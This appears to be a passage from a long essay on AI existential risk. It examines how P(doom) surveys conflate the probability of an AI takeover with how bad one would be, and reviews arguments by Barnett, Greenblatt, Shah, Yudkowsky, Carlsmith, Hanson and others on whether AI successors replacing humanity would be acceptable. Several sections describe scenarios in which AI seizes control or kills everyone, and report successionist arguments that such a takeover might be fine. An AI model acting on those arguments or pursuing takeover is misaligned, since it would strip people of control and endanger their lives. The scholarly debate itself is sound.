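A long-running question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks whether there will be no living humans on Earth on 1 January 2100. It defines humans as biological creatures who descend from people alive around 2000 through an unbroken chain of live births, or who could have children with them. AI systems and digital copies of human minds don't count.

Without the small print, two forecasters could agree on every detail of the future and still give opposite answers. Suppose both expect that by 2100 everyone will have moved into a computer as a digital mind. One thinks of these minds as people and answers that humans will survive, while the other thinks that humans will have died out. The small print makes both of them answer that there will be no humans left. It also makes the question useless as a measure of D, because a forecaster who longs for a digital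 future and one who dreads it will give the same number. (The words "on Earth" have their own effect, since the answer would also be yes if everyone had moved to Mars.)

Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, has a market on AI researchers' median P(doom). The market defines doom as "human extinction or outcomes that are similarly bad", so researchers have to decide which outcomes are that bad, and traders have to predict what the researchers will decide.

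### Two respondents and one average

Two researchers, Ana and Ben, each think there is a 40% chance that AI will end human control. Ana thinks every such outcome would be extremely bad. Ben thinks a quarter of them would be, and that in the rest people would live well and the AI systems would do worthwhile things. A survey asks them for the probability of an extremely bad outcome caused by AI ending human control.

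| | Ana | Ben | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that AI ends human control | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of those outcomes that would be extremely bad | 100% | 25% | 62.5% |
| Answer to the survey | 40% | 10% | 25% |

The survey reports a mean of 25%, but neither Ana nor Ben thinks the chance of losing control is 25%, or that the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 25%. The mean doesn't measure their values either, since Ana's 100% and Ben's 25% describe those much better. A newspaper would probably report that experts disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control, even though Ana and Ben agree about that.

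Suppose the survey is repeated two years later and the mean has risen to 37.5%. Perhaps a run of incidents has persuaded Ana and Ben that the probability of losing control is 60%, so Ana answers 60% and Ben 15%. Or perhaps their forecasts haven't changed, but Ben has come to doubt that AI systems are conscious and now calls 87.5% of the outcomes extremely bad, so he answers 35%. Ana still answers 40%, and the mean is also 37.5%. A government might respond to the first change by funding better ways to control AI, and the second would be a reason to study more closely what AI systems are like.

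The general version of the AI Impacts question had a median answer of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Much of that increase probably came from changed forecasts, since AI had improved quickly and the researchers expected human-level machines sooner. But we can't tell from the two medians whether some researchers had just become less comfortable with the idea of living under AI.

### Why lists of P(doom) have the same fault

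Journalists and researchers collect P(doom) figures from well-known people and list them side by side. This makes Ana and Ben's problem worse, because each person may have answered a different question.

In September 2026, several AI researchers gave their estimates within days of one another, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records three of them. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

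Irving's 50% is five times Hubinger's 10%, but the two may not disagree, because a steady risk of 10% a decade would reach 50% after about 66 years. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought regulation or a slowdown was as likely as not, and that it would cut the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%. News reports can lose such details. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", but its summary says "this decade", which would leave just over three years.

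Those three researchers were all talking about extinction, but other estimates are about different outcomes. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Although the headline mentions extinction, Christiano's words are also consistent with a future in which almost everyone survives, which he clearly thinks would still be terrible if we lost control.

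Wikipedia's list of P(doom) estimates includes 50% from Geoffrey Hinton. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the list as estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence. But its footnote quotes Wikipedia's own definition, the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes", which is wider and depends on what one counts as a catastrophe. Under that definition, LeCun and a successionist could both truthfully report a P(doom) near zero.

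A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared that survey's results with about 15 earlier estimates and found them roughly the fourth highest. The commenter pointed out that one of the estimates covered only AI systems working against humans and that Christiano's covered only one type of alignment failure. Any ranking of these estimates therefore partly reflects how much each person's definition includes.

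### A pair of questions that keeps them apart

Some pollsters already ask about different AI outcomes separately. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely various outcomes were. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. So at least 10% of the sample thought the first outcome was at least somewhat likely but not the second. YouGov didn't ask these people how bad they thought losing control would be.

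Two questions would be enough to find out.

1. What is the probability that, before 2100, AI systems will control most of the world's armies, infrastructure and money, and that no human institution will be able to take that control back? Include cases in which people agreed to this, and cases in which nobody survived.
2. Suppose you learn that this has happened. How would the result compare with a future in which people had stayed in control? Divide 100% among "much worse", "somewhat worse", "about as good" and "better".

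The first question contains no words like "doom" or "severe", so Ana and Ben should both answer 40%. The second is about what they think would follow a takeover, and their answers should reveal the disagreement that the 25% average didn't show. Everyone has to answer the second question, including people who answered 1% to the first, because otherwise the survey wouldn't record their views on D.

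The words "suppose you learn" prompt optimists to picture the AI systems most likely to seize power, which may not be the decent ones they expect. A longer survey could ask the second question twice, once about people alive at the time and once about everything that comes later. That would separate H from r and show which respondents give little weight to the distant future.

The researchers would also need to multiply each person's answers together before averaging across people. Suppose one respondent puts the probability of a takeover at 40% and is certain that it would make the future much worse, while another puts it at 10% and is certain that it would be fine. The average probability of a takeover is 25%, and the average probability that it would be much worse is 50%. Multiplying those averages gives a 12.5% chance of a takeover that makes the future much worse. But that chance is 40%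 by the first person's answers and zero by the second's, which averages to 20%. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because the person who thinks a takeover is more likely also thinks it would be worse.

Answers to the second question would still depend partly on forecasts, such as whether AI systems will be conscious. Some people might not want to tell a stranger that they would be content for AI to replace humanity, and people will interpret "much worse" differently. AI Impacts already tests its questions by asking people to think aloud as they answer, and doing the same here would show whether respondents were imagining the same takeover in both questions.

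## What would have to be true for a takeover not to be bad?

Someone who tells a pollster that an AI-run future would be "about as good" as a human-run one puts r close to 1. People rarely write out the argument for this view, but it needs three premises.

1. The value of a future does not depend on what kind of being lives in it.
2. The AI systems that took over would be conscious, or would be able to have well-being in some other way.
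3. Their civilisation would contain about as much well-being as a human-run one.

If all three are true, a takeover destroys little or none of F. The premise about impartiality is a moral claim, so no discovery about AI could refute it. Whether AI systems would be conscious is partly a scientific question and partly a philosophical one. The comparison of the two civilisations is a forecast, and a very ambitious one, since neither exists yet and both might last for millions of years. (A takeover could also leave r near 1 without any conscious AI, if the systems in charge looked after an enormous and happy human population. That is a different argument, and it needs a forecast of how AI rulers would treat people.)

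### What alignment is worth on three moral views

Barnett gives one of the fullest versions of the argument in his April 2024 essay. He asks how valuable it would be to align AI systems with human preferences, and answers separately for three moral perspectives.

For a total utilitarian, a being counts if it is conscious or, in another version of the view, if it has preferences. Barnett compares a person's wish for a luxury wristwatch with an AI system's wish to make a paperclip. Neither wish seems much worthier to him, but satisfying either could make a conscious being happy. Alignment would change what AI systems want, but a satisfied system with odd wants adds as much well-being as one with human wants. So for a total utilitarian, alignment helps only if it leads to more or happier beings.

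Alignment might matter to a total utilitarian if it made AI systems more likely to be conscious, but Barnett sees little reason why it should, since companies would probably train aligned and unaligned systems in much the same way. It might also make AI systems more likely to want to create conscious beings, because some humans are total utilitarians and aligned systems would share their preferences. Barnett finds this more plausible but still weak, because few people are total utilitarians, and when people breed large numbers of conscious creatures, it is mostly to use them, for instance as meat. Most people also want to leave wild places alone, while a total utilitarian might prefer to cover a nature reserve with data centres full of happy AI systems. AI systems that cared less about nature could therefore produce more of what the total utilitarian wants. Barnett concludes that alignment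 is close to neutral from a total utilitarian's point of view.

He finds alignment clearly valuable on the other two. Human species preservationism values the survival of the species itself. Most people badly want not to die, so AI systems that shared their preferences would probably keep them alive, and the species with them. If what matters is the people alive now or in the next hundred years or so, the case is stronger still, because alignment would benefit them directly. (These two views part ways over delaying AI, since a delay costs present people whatever AI could have done for them.)

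Barnett finds the total utilitarian view and the view about present people the most compelling. His near-neutral verdict therefore applies to F, and he has a separate view about H.

### Well-being on purpose and by accident

Barnett wrote that, even with aligned AI, economic efficiency would mostly decide whether AI workers were conscious, and that it would have much the same effect in an AI-run economy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that this missed where most of the value would come from. He expects nearly all future value to come from people or AI systems who set out to create it, because someone who designs minds to have good lives can fit far more well-being into each computer than an economy produces by accident.

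A small share of a civilisation's computers could produce most of its well-being. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 95% of the computers do ordinary business and yield 1 unit of well-being each, while the other 5% run minds designed for good lives and yield 1,000 units each. For every hundred computers, business contributes 95 units and the designed lives contribute 5,000, or about 98% of the total.

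Greenblatt also thinks the people who care most about doing good with computers could end up with most of them. In his example, 10% of people want to use vast amounts of computing to do good, and 90% compete for status. The status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars, which don't require much computing, so the altruists could buy most of the computing cheaply.

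Barnett answered that pleasure counts the same whether someone creates it for selfish or altruistic reasons, so an AI system that gave itself intense happiness would add as much value as one that gave the same happiness to another system. Greenblatt objected that selfish beings have no particular reason to create more beings, and that ten billion people enjoying themselves would use very little of what the universe offers. Barnett pointed out that this could count against alignment, because a small, very rich human population might contain less well-being than a much larger population of poorer AI systems. Greenblatt thought that both would be negligible next to what deliberate effort could achieve.

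Rohin Shah, who also works on alignment, put the case for human control as a toy model. Imagine a million possible sets of values, of which humanity holds a thousand, including yours. An AI aligned with humanity would give your values a weight of 1/1,000. An unaligned AI picks some number of sets, S, at random from the million. The chance that yours is among them is S/1,000,000, and if it is, it gets a weight of 1/S. Its expected weight is

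(S/1,000,000) × (1/S) = 1/1,000,000,

which is a thousand times less than under the aligned AI, whatever S is.

The model assumes that an unaligned AI is no more likely to arrive at your values than at any others. Barnett denies this for total utilitarianism, which he considers a simple enough idea for many kinds of conscious being to stumble on. Humans aren't very utilitarian, so AI systems could easily match or exceed them. He compared this to building pyramids. Humans aren't obsessed with pyramids, so we shouldn't be surprised if aliens or AI systems turned out to like them just as much. Shah replied that he would expect AI systems to build fewer pyramids, because humans probably had particular reasons for building theirs. In the same way, he thinks that some humans are utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and the full explanation probably includes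 things that AI systems would lack. (How much of this training could pass on to them is a question of its own.)

If Greenblatt is right that deliberate effort matters most, r depends mainly on h, the share of resources that a human-run future would devote to creating good lives, and a, the share that an AI-run future would. If both civilisations were equally good at creating such lives, r would be roughly a/h. With h at 1%, r is 0.1 if a is 0.1%, and 3 if a is 3%. They might not be equally good at it, because civilisations can disagree about which experiences are good. Greenblatt thinks that, by one civilisation's standards, another could easily get a hundred times less value from the same amount of computing. The indifference premise requires a and h to be about equal, but small shares can easily differ by a factor of ten, and Barnett's reasons for doubting that humans would do better don't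 show that a and h would be close.

Greenblatt added that if Barnett were right that neither humans nor unaligned AI systems would do much to create good lives, humanity should hand most of its resources to a successor carefully built to create them, because an accidental successor would waste nearly as much as humans would.

### Is our ignorance symmetric?

In a later exchange, Barnett asked what reason anyone has, other than bias towards their own species, to assume that an AI civilisation would be worth less than a human one. He argued that it could be worth far more or far less, and that we should suspend judgement because we have little information either way.

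This is a fair reply to anyone who treats an AI takeover like an asteroid strike and sets r at 0 without an argument. But suspending judgement isn't the same as setting r at 1. Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth ten times as much as a human one or a tenth as much. The average r is then (10 + 0.1)/2 = 5.05, which makes a takeover look very good. But if we measure the human future in units of the AI one, the human future is equally likely to be worth ten times as much or a tenth as much, so on average it is worth 5.05 times the AI future.

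Whether the human or the AI future has the higher expected value depends on which one's value we are unsure about. If the human future is worth 1 and the AI future is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0.1, the AI future has the higher expected value. If the AI future is worth 1 and the human future is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0.1, the human future does. If one is worth 10 and the other 1, and we have no idea which is which, they tie. We don't know which future is better in any of these cases, but only the last supports indifference between them.

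We also know more about a human-run future than an AI-run one. A human-run future would contain beings that we know can be happy, and some of them would probably share the values of the person making the estimate, who is also human. If AI systems took power against people's wishes, that would be some evidence about those systems. Barnett can reply that humanity's record includes slavery and factory farming, and that the peaceful, lawful takeover he expects would be much weaker evidence against AI systems than a violent one. Those replies have some force, but they rely on evidence, which contradicts the claim that we have none.

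Even if our ignorance were symmetric, it would give total utilitarians a reason to keep the choice open. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0 or 2. A takeover now is worth F on average, the same as keeping human control for good. But people who kept control might find out which it was. If r turned out to be 2, they could hand over the future deliberately and get 2F, and if it turned out to be 0, they could keep F. If q is the probability that they would find out and act on what they learned, keeping control is worth

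½ × F + ½ × (1 + q)F = (1 + q/2)F.

With q at 50%, that is 25% more than an immediate takeover would be worth.

A commenter on Barnett's essay made this argument without the numbers. Barnett replied that it favours the values of the human species in a way he finds arbitrary. Each generation dies and another replaces it, so waiting also hands the future to people other than those alive today. Greenblatt pointed out that keeping the option is valuable only if the people in charge later would use it reasonably, which is what q represents in the sum above. If people would never hand anything over, however deserving the AI systems were, q is 0 and waiting gains nothing. An AI regime could in principle hand power back if the human future looked better, but someone who expects humans to cling to power can hardly count on AI systems to give it up.

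### Do small differences in values ruin a future?

Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect r to be close to 0. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he claims that any future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagines a cosmopolitan critic who thinks it bigoted to mind a galaxy full of agents nothing like us, all finding great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky doesn't mind strange beings, and he expects a good future to be incomprehensible to people today, but he thinks it would have to grow out of human values.

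He also names values other than the dislike of boredom whose loss alone could be enough to spoil the future. People who didn't care about contact with reality might live inside machines that simulate pleasant experiences. If concern for consciousness were lost, a civilisation might thrive with nobody there to enjoy it.

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for this is "extremal Goodhart", a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it a target. Among the desserts in a cookbook, the sweeter ones might tend to please diners more, but someone who searched every possible dish for the sweetest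 would end up with pure sweetener. Similarly, an AI system's values might agree with ours about everyday life, yet the way of arranging a galaxy that they ranked highest might be no better by our standards than one picked at random.

Carlsmith points out that this argument applies to people as well as AI. Some of his friends would be content with simulated lives, or with repeating the best possible experience forever, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would destroy almost everything of value if they controlled the future. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, agree about most ordinary decisions with negative utilitarians, who mainly want to prevent suffering. But if they had a whole universe to arrange, the first group would fill it with bliss and the second would empty it. If we took the argument far enough, nobody could trust anyone else with the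 future, or even trust themselves after reading a book that changed them a little.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people would use the universe far better than a machine that filled it with paperclips. He points out that the argument doesn't explain when and why two sets of values diverge, and that it assumes someone will optimise the future extremely hard. A defender of Yudkowsky could say that humans would come to agree if they thought long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that still needs a defence.

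Barnett told Shah that the utilitarian values he has in mind are broad enough to survive many changes to the world. If they were so fragile that AI would lose them, he said, we shouldn't expect future humans to keep them either.

Fragility could lower the value of the human-run future as well as the AI-run one. Suppose a person expects a human-run future to achieve 20% of the best they can imagine, and an AI-run one to achieve 1%. Then r is 0.05. Now suppose they decide that values are so fragile that other people would do no better than AI, and both futures would achieve 1%. Then r rises to 1, but only because they expect less of the human-run future. A low r therefore requires values to be moderately fragile, so that AI values would ruin the future but differences between humans would not. If differences between humans turn out to be harmless, that is some reason to hope that small differences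 between humans and AI systems would be too.

### Successors without experiences

An AI civilisation might share our ideas about art and fairness and still have no experiences at all. Barnett thinks this is unlikely. Many people think octopuses are conscious, and their last common ancestor with humans was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If both are conscious, consciousness probably evolved more than once, which suggests that capable minds tend to develop it. He adds that most theories of consciousness give little importance to biology. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious, roughly speaking, when the brain makes it available to many of its processes at once, and a computer could do something similar.

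Neither point settles the matter. Octopuses and humans are both animals whose nervous systems evolved to keep a body alive, so they may share something relevant that software lacks. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça, 2024) points out that theories that treat the right kind of computation as enough for consciousness make strong assumptions. It also describes a behavioural test by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, in which people ask a machine whether it thinks of itself as more than its physical self and see how it handles ideas such as reincarnation. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass. The test is therefore hard to rely on, because a model trained on a great deal of human writing about the soul could answer well whether or not it was conscious.

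Lavazza and Vilaça also consider how much value unconscious successors would have. They don't want humans to be replaced, but they think people should have a fallback in case climate change or an incurable virus brings humanity close to extinction. They imagine humanoid robots that reproduce the memories, character and habits of particular people. In their view, unconscious robots of this kind would preserve only part of the value of the human world, but could still treat one another well. The robots might also one day restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution, until sentient beings like us existed again.

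The philosopher Alexandre Erler is more doubtful in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their paper. He asks how many of us would want to live much longer if we spent the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything we did, even if we gained encyclopaedic knowledge or became brilliant pianists. He also imagines a world of systems like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, making endless advances in science and culture with no conscious observer. Some philosophers could see some value in such a world because they think knowledge, achievement and satisfied desires can be good for someone even without experience. Erler accepts that this is possible, but doubts that these goods would be worth much without any experience.

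Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even a superintelligence that wiped us out might be a "super-successor", since humans would have created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and had both good and bad descendants. Erler thinks such a successor is unlikely in the usual scenarios, where people build a powerful tool that pursues its purpose in a perverse way, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Nobody would have designed that tool to have experiences or moral worth, so there would be little reason to expect it to have either.

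If unconscious successors would be worth nothing, the chance of getting them lowers the average r, as the chance of unworthy successors did for Faggella. If the AI systems in a takeover are 70% likely to be conscious, conscious ones would have to produce about 1.4 times as much value as humans for the average r to reach 1. At 30%, they would have to produce about 3.3 times as much. Barnett considers the 70% case and replies that AI systems could be more conscious than humans, or could get more well-being out of the same energy and matter, in which case r could reach 1 or go well above it. But without a good reason to expect a large enough advantage, the uncertainty about consciousness keeps the average r below 1.

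Consciousness also makes suffering possible. One commenter, who broadly agreed with Barnett, worried that fear and stress would be useful to intelligent minds and so might be common in an AI civilisation. Suppose again that the AI systems are 70% likely to be conscious, and that conscious ones are equally likely to produce a future worth 2F or −F. The average r is then 0.35 × 2 − 0.35 × 1 = 0.35.

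### Dying out and being gone

Philosophers who disagree about human extinction often agree that killing everyone would be terrible, but differ over what would be bad about the world afterwards. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct, much like dying from being dead. Nearly everyone accepts that Going Extinct is bad at least insofar as it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short against their will. Torres sorts the views that go beyond this into three groups.

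Equivalence views hold that the process of Going Extinct is the only bad thing about extinction. Further-loss views hold that Being Extinct is bad as well, because it would prevent things such as future happiness, the completion of science, and more music and jokes. Pro-extinctionist views hold that Being Extinct would be better than carrying on, for example because life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species.

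Torres illustrates the difference with a catastrophe that kills more and more people over a week. On nearly all these views, each death makes the catastrophe worse. When the last person dies, the badness levels off on an equivalence view, jumps on a further-loss view and falls on a pro-extinctionist view. The philosopher Derek Parfit, a further-loss theorist, thought the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between killing 99% and killing nobody.

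An AI system could cause extinction in very different ways. In one of Torres's examples, a superintelligence uses genuinely good arguments to persuade everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. In another, it attacks with drones and engineered pathogens.

| View | AI persuades everyone to stop having children | AI kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Not bad | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths |
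| Further-loss | A tragedy, though nobody dies early | Terrible, and often mainly because of the lost future |
| Pro-extinctionist | Good | Terrible while it happens, but the world afterwards is better |

Torres, who broadly holds an equivalence view, thinks that this kind of killing would be so horrific that we might have very strong reasons to prevent it even if the lost future doesn't count. It could also cause a kind of suffering that other disasters don't, because people couldn't comfort each other, as they usually do in a crisis, by saying that it isn't the end of the world.

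Going Extinct corresponds roughly to H, and Being Extinct to the loss of F. An equivalence theorist's D is therefore close to H, and a further-loss theorist adds (1 − r)F. But Torres mostly considers AI systems that have no moral value, whereas successionists expect something valuable to replace humanity. Torres notes that some further-loss views count as pro-extinctionist if "humanity" means only *Homo sapiens*. For example, a total utilitarian who expects AI systems to have better lives than people would regret an empty universe but welcome one full of happy AI systems.

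For someone who welcomes extinction because existence contains too much suffering, F is negative. They should hope that the AI systems that replace us are unconscious, which is the outcome a successionist should fear most. If the systems were conscious and suffered as much as we do, r would be 1 and nothing would have improved.

### What is left when r is 1

Suppose the whole argument for indifference succeeds and r is exactly 1. Then

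D = H + (1 − 1)F = H.

Even if the long-term future were not lost, the harm to people now alive would be the same. If AI systems killed eight billion people who had an average of forty years left, they would destroy 320 billion years of life, however well their own civilisation went afterwards. A takeover that killed no one could still leave people subject to rulers they couldn't remove. Someone who counts only pleasure and pain would see no harm in this unless it made people unhappy, but someone who thinks it harms people to lose control over their own lives would object even if they were comfortable.

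None of the three premises reduces H, and the impartiality premise even supports taking it seriously. If a life matters equally whether the being is human or artificial, killing a person to make room for a happy AI system is no more acceptable than killing one person to make room for another.

Barnett, who counts the deaths of people now alive as a serious harm, doesn't think losing them all in a takeover would be far worse than losing them to ageing over several decades, which will happen anyway without great advances in medicine. But H measures the difference a takeover makes, which includes the decades people would otherwise have lived. War deaths are harms for the same reason, even though every victim would have died eventually.

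Barnett uses two imagined futures to argue that people care less about the survival of the species than they think. In one, everyone alive gets a hundred more years in a utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone gets two hellish years and a painful death, and a new population of humans replaces them. He suspects that most people would choose the first, and he is probably right. But the two futures differ greatly in H, so the choice mainly shows that people care about H. To test whether they also care who comes next, we would have to give everyone the same hundred good years in both futures and vary only what follows.

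For a strict total utilitarian, H is tiny compared with F. On the figures in Thornley's charity example, an r of 1.0000001 would outweigh the deaths of everyone now alive, and an r of 0.9999999 would more than double the harm. Nobody can estimate r that precisely, so a total utilitarian can't comfortably settle on indifference. Their verdict on killing everyone alive depends on whether their best guess for r is above or below 1.

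Most people would find that a disturbing way to decide. Some people, including Barnett, avoid it by giving extra weight to those who already exist. Others think that killing people wrongs them, and that the happiness of later beings can't make up for it. On either view, a person can accept that an AI-run future would be as good as a human one, or even somewhat better, and still call a takeover that killed everyone a catastrophe.

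## What do the metaphors of AI as children or descendants assume about inherited values?

Hanson calls AI systems our descendants, and Barnett compares an AI takeover to one human generation replacing another. Writers have described AI in family terms since at least the 1980s. These terms are reassuring because children rarely destroy their parents and because it is normal for children to inherit from them. Whether either reassurance applies to AI depends mostly on how fully AI systems would inherit human values.

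### From "mind children" to "offspring"

The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, popularised the image of AI as humanity's children with his book *Mind Children* (1988). He wrote that the machines of his day still needed "parental care", but that within a century they would grow as complex as people and then surpass them. He expected the human race to lose its place to "its own artificial progeny", but denied that this would be oblivion.

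Moravec started from the fact that people inherit genes from their parents, and languages, skills and ideas from the culture around them. He pointed out that people store more and more of this culture outside their bodies, in libraries and computers. Once machines could maintain, copy and improve themselves, they could pass the culture from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies to carry it. Moravec's mind children therefore inherit our culture but not our biology. In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review of the book, Brad Leithauser used an image less like a family, a division in the tree of life deeper than the one between plants and animals.

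In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected people on Earth to be safe with these children because of law, taxes and engineering, and he left little to the children's upbringing. His plans for them were unlike those parents normally make. Small programs that rewarded or discouraged recent actions would determine what a robot liked. People would write the law into the machines that ran automated companies, tax those companies to pay everyone a pension, and keep the vote for themselves. Lawful companies would have a duty to suppress any that went rogue. He expected "few qualms" about keeping even very superior machines in bondage, because engineers could build them to enjoy it.

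He was less reassuring about space. Machines there would redesign themselves without human voters, so the laws built into them would matter less and less. A being that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and he thought this might routinely happen to people who stayed on Earth too long before leaving to upgrade themselves. He still expected some decency to survive, because beings that live a very long time gain from a reputation for keeping their word.

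Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the metaphor its best-known form when he answered the title question of *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994) with "Yes, but they will be our children." Most of the essay is about people replacing worn-out organs, then parts of their brains, until they have turned themselves into machines, so some of his robots are future versions of us. A person who replaced their brain bit by bit might keep their memories and friendships, which a company's new AI model never had. Minsky also asked who should decide what these children are like, and thought it was our job to make sure evolution's work didn't end in "meaningless waste". So he didn't think the outcome would be good just because they were our children.

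The phrase "mind children" still covers both kinds of successor. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, recounts a Silicon Valley dinner where, by one guest's account, the host marvelled that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said people can choose whether to call AI systems our offspring and be proud of them, or to say that they aren't us and be horrified. If people can choose the label, it is no evidence of what the systems will do. Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat a child. They wouldn't plan for their son to become president, but they would try to teach him honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, and said that children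 will always develop values that seem strange to their parents. He agreed, though, that change should be voluntary, which would rule out a takeover by force.

### What "descendant" can mean

Calling something a descendant can mean that we caused it to exist, that it resembles us, or that it is entitled to inherit from us. Human children usually fit all three descriptions, so people rarely have to ask which one matters. AI systems could fit some but not others.

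| Meaning of "descendant" | Does it fit AI? | Effect on p | Effect on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| We caused it to exist | Yes | None | None |
| It resembles us | Partly, and researchers can test how far | Lower, if the systems share people's reluctance to harm others | Lower, if they share what makes human lives worth living |
| It is entitled to inherit | This is a moral question | None | Lower, but only if the entitlement covers how the successor got control |

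Creating something brings a duty to take care over it, but doesn't make the thing an heir. A dangerous virus created in a laboratory, for example, has no claim to inherit the laboratory.

It matters whether our descendants share our values, but being human doesn't guarantee that they will, and it may not be necessary. Patel pointed out that the Nazis were human, and that we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. By most people's standards, an AI system that cared about fairness and other people's pain would be a better heir than a generation of Nazis.

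Adopted children inherit too, so entitlement doesn't require shared genes. But heirs normally receive property because the owner has died or has decided to give it away, and courts in many countries refuse to let a murderer inherit from the victim. Even if AI systems had some claim on the future, a takeover that killed people or overrode their wishes would not be an inheritance in the ordinary sense. Sutton warns people against feeling entitled to a future that suits them because they "are here first". That may be a good reason not to claim the whole future for humanity, but it doesn't entitle anyone else to the future.

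### Why the metaphor reassures people twice

Someone who hears AI systems described as our children may conclude that they won't attack us, which makes takeover seem less likely, and that it would be natural for them to replace us, which makes takeover seem less bad. The speaker may not have argued for either conclusion.

Children seldom harm their parents, for several reasons. They become attached to their parents and depend on them for years, and the police would intervene if a child became violent. They also have little to gain, because their parents will grow old and die anyway. An AI system might have none of these reasons, so someone who uses the metaphor to argue that a takeover is unlikely needs to say which ones would still apply.

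Taken literally, the metaphor also implies that AI will end up in charge. Adult children take over nearly everything their parents ran, usually without violence, so the analogy makes violent displacement look rare and peaceful displacement look almost certain. A listener who takes "they will be our children" as a reason to expect humans to stay in control has misunderstood the metaphor.

Both reassurances depend on AI systems resembling us in their values, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too, as was the case for the optimist who expected AI systems to be decent.

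### One generation after another

Everyone alive today will die, and people who don't exist yet will run the world. Barnett argues that replacement by AI is functionally similar, because one intelligent group dies out and another carries on civilisation. His comparison doesn't depend on children loving their parents. In his view, people who find replacement by AI uniquely catastrophic are usually species preservationists.

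The comparison leaves out H and the fact that human generations overlap. Parents and teachers have about twenty years to influence children before the children hold much power, and the children then gain power gradually, while their elders can still object. A sudden AI takeover would have no such overlap, but a gradual one might if people used the time to correct the systems they were handing work to.

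People can fear AI successors without putting any special value on the human species. Shah, answering Barnett, said it would also be pretty bad if future humans believed that glory lay only in war and that they had a duty to enslave their enemies. He worries more about unaligned AI than about future humans because he shares more background with the humans, so he expects their values to be closer to his. New evidence could change that forecast. Someone who cared about the species itself would prefer the warlike humans even to a kind AI.

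Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in such arguments to see whether they favour an arbitrary group. This test exposes some prejudices. But North Americans have good evidence that people elsewhere feel pain, love their children and enjoy music, so they have little reason to expect a future without North Americans to lack those things. Whether a future without humans would lack them is still in dispute.

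### Hanson's argument from value drift

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill us all. *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) summarises their case roughly as follows.

1. Knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in new circumstances. It would have been hard to predict that evolution would produce a species that likes sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories, and sex with contraception.
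2. So we can't predict what today's AI systems will want once they are far more powerful than we are.
3. They could achieve most of the things they might want more easily by killing us, so they will kill us.
4. Minds that feel joy or embody anything of value are rare, so the AI systems that replace us will probably contain little value.

Hanson replies that this argument proves too much, because selection and training will also change our human descendants. If people split any future population into a small "us" and a much larger, changed "them", the same steps imply that "they" will kill "us" and that neither group will be happy. We would then have to prevent any large, changed population from ever existing, even one made up of our great-grandchildren. Hanson takes this as a sign that the premises are wrong. He doubts that joy is rare, that past training predicts nothing about later wants,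 and that all human influence on AI must happen early. He thinks people might instead have a long period to watch how AI systems behave and reward the behavior they like.

Only part of Hanson's argument is about whether AI would attack us. If he is right that people will have time to correct AI systems, a violent takeover is less likely. If he is right that joy is common, an AI-run future would be worth more, even if AI had taken power by force.

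Commenters on a repost of the essay disagreed about how unpredictable the results of selection are. One argued that sucralose was foreseeable. Evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, so an invention that set off the detector without providing the energy was always likely to be popular. If that is right, people might be able to foresee and prevent similar failures in AI. Another accepted this for sweeteners but not for poetry, chess or monasticism, and suspected that we could use the theory to predict that training will go wrong, but not how.

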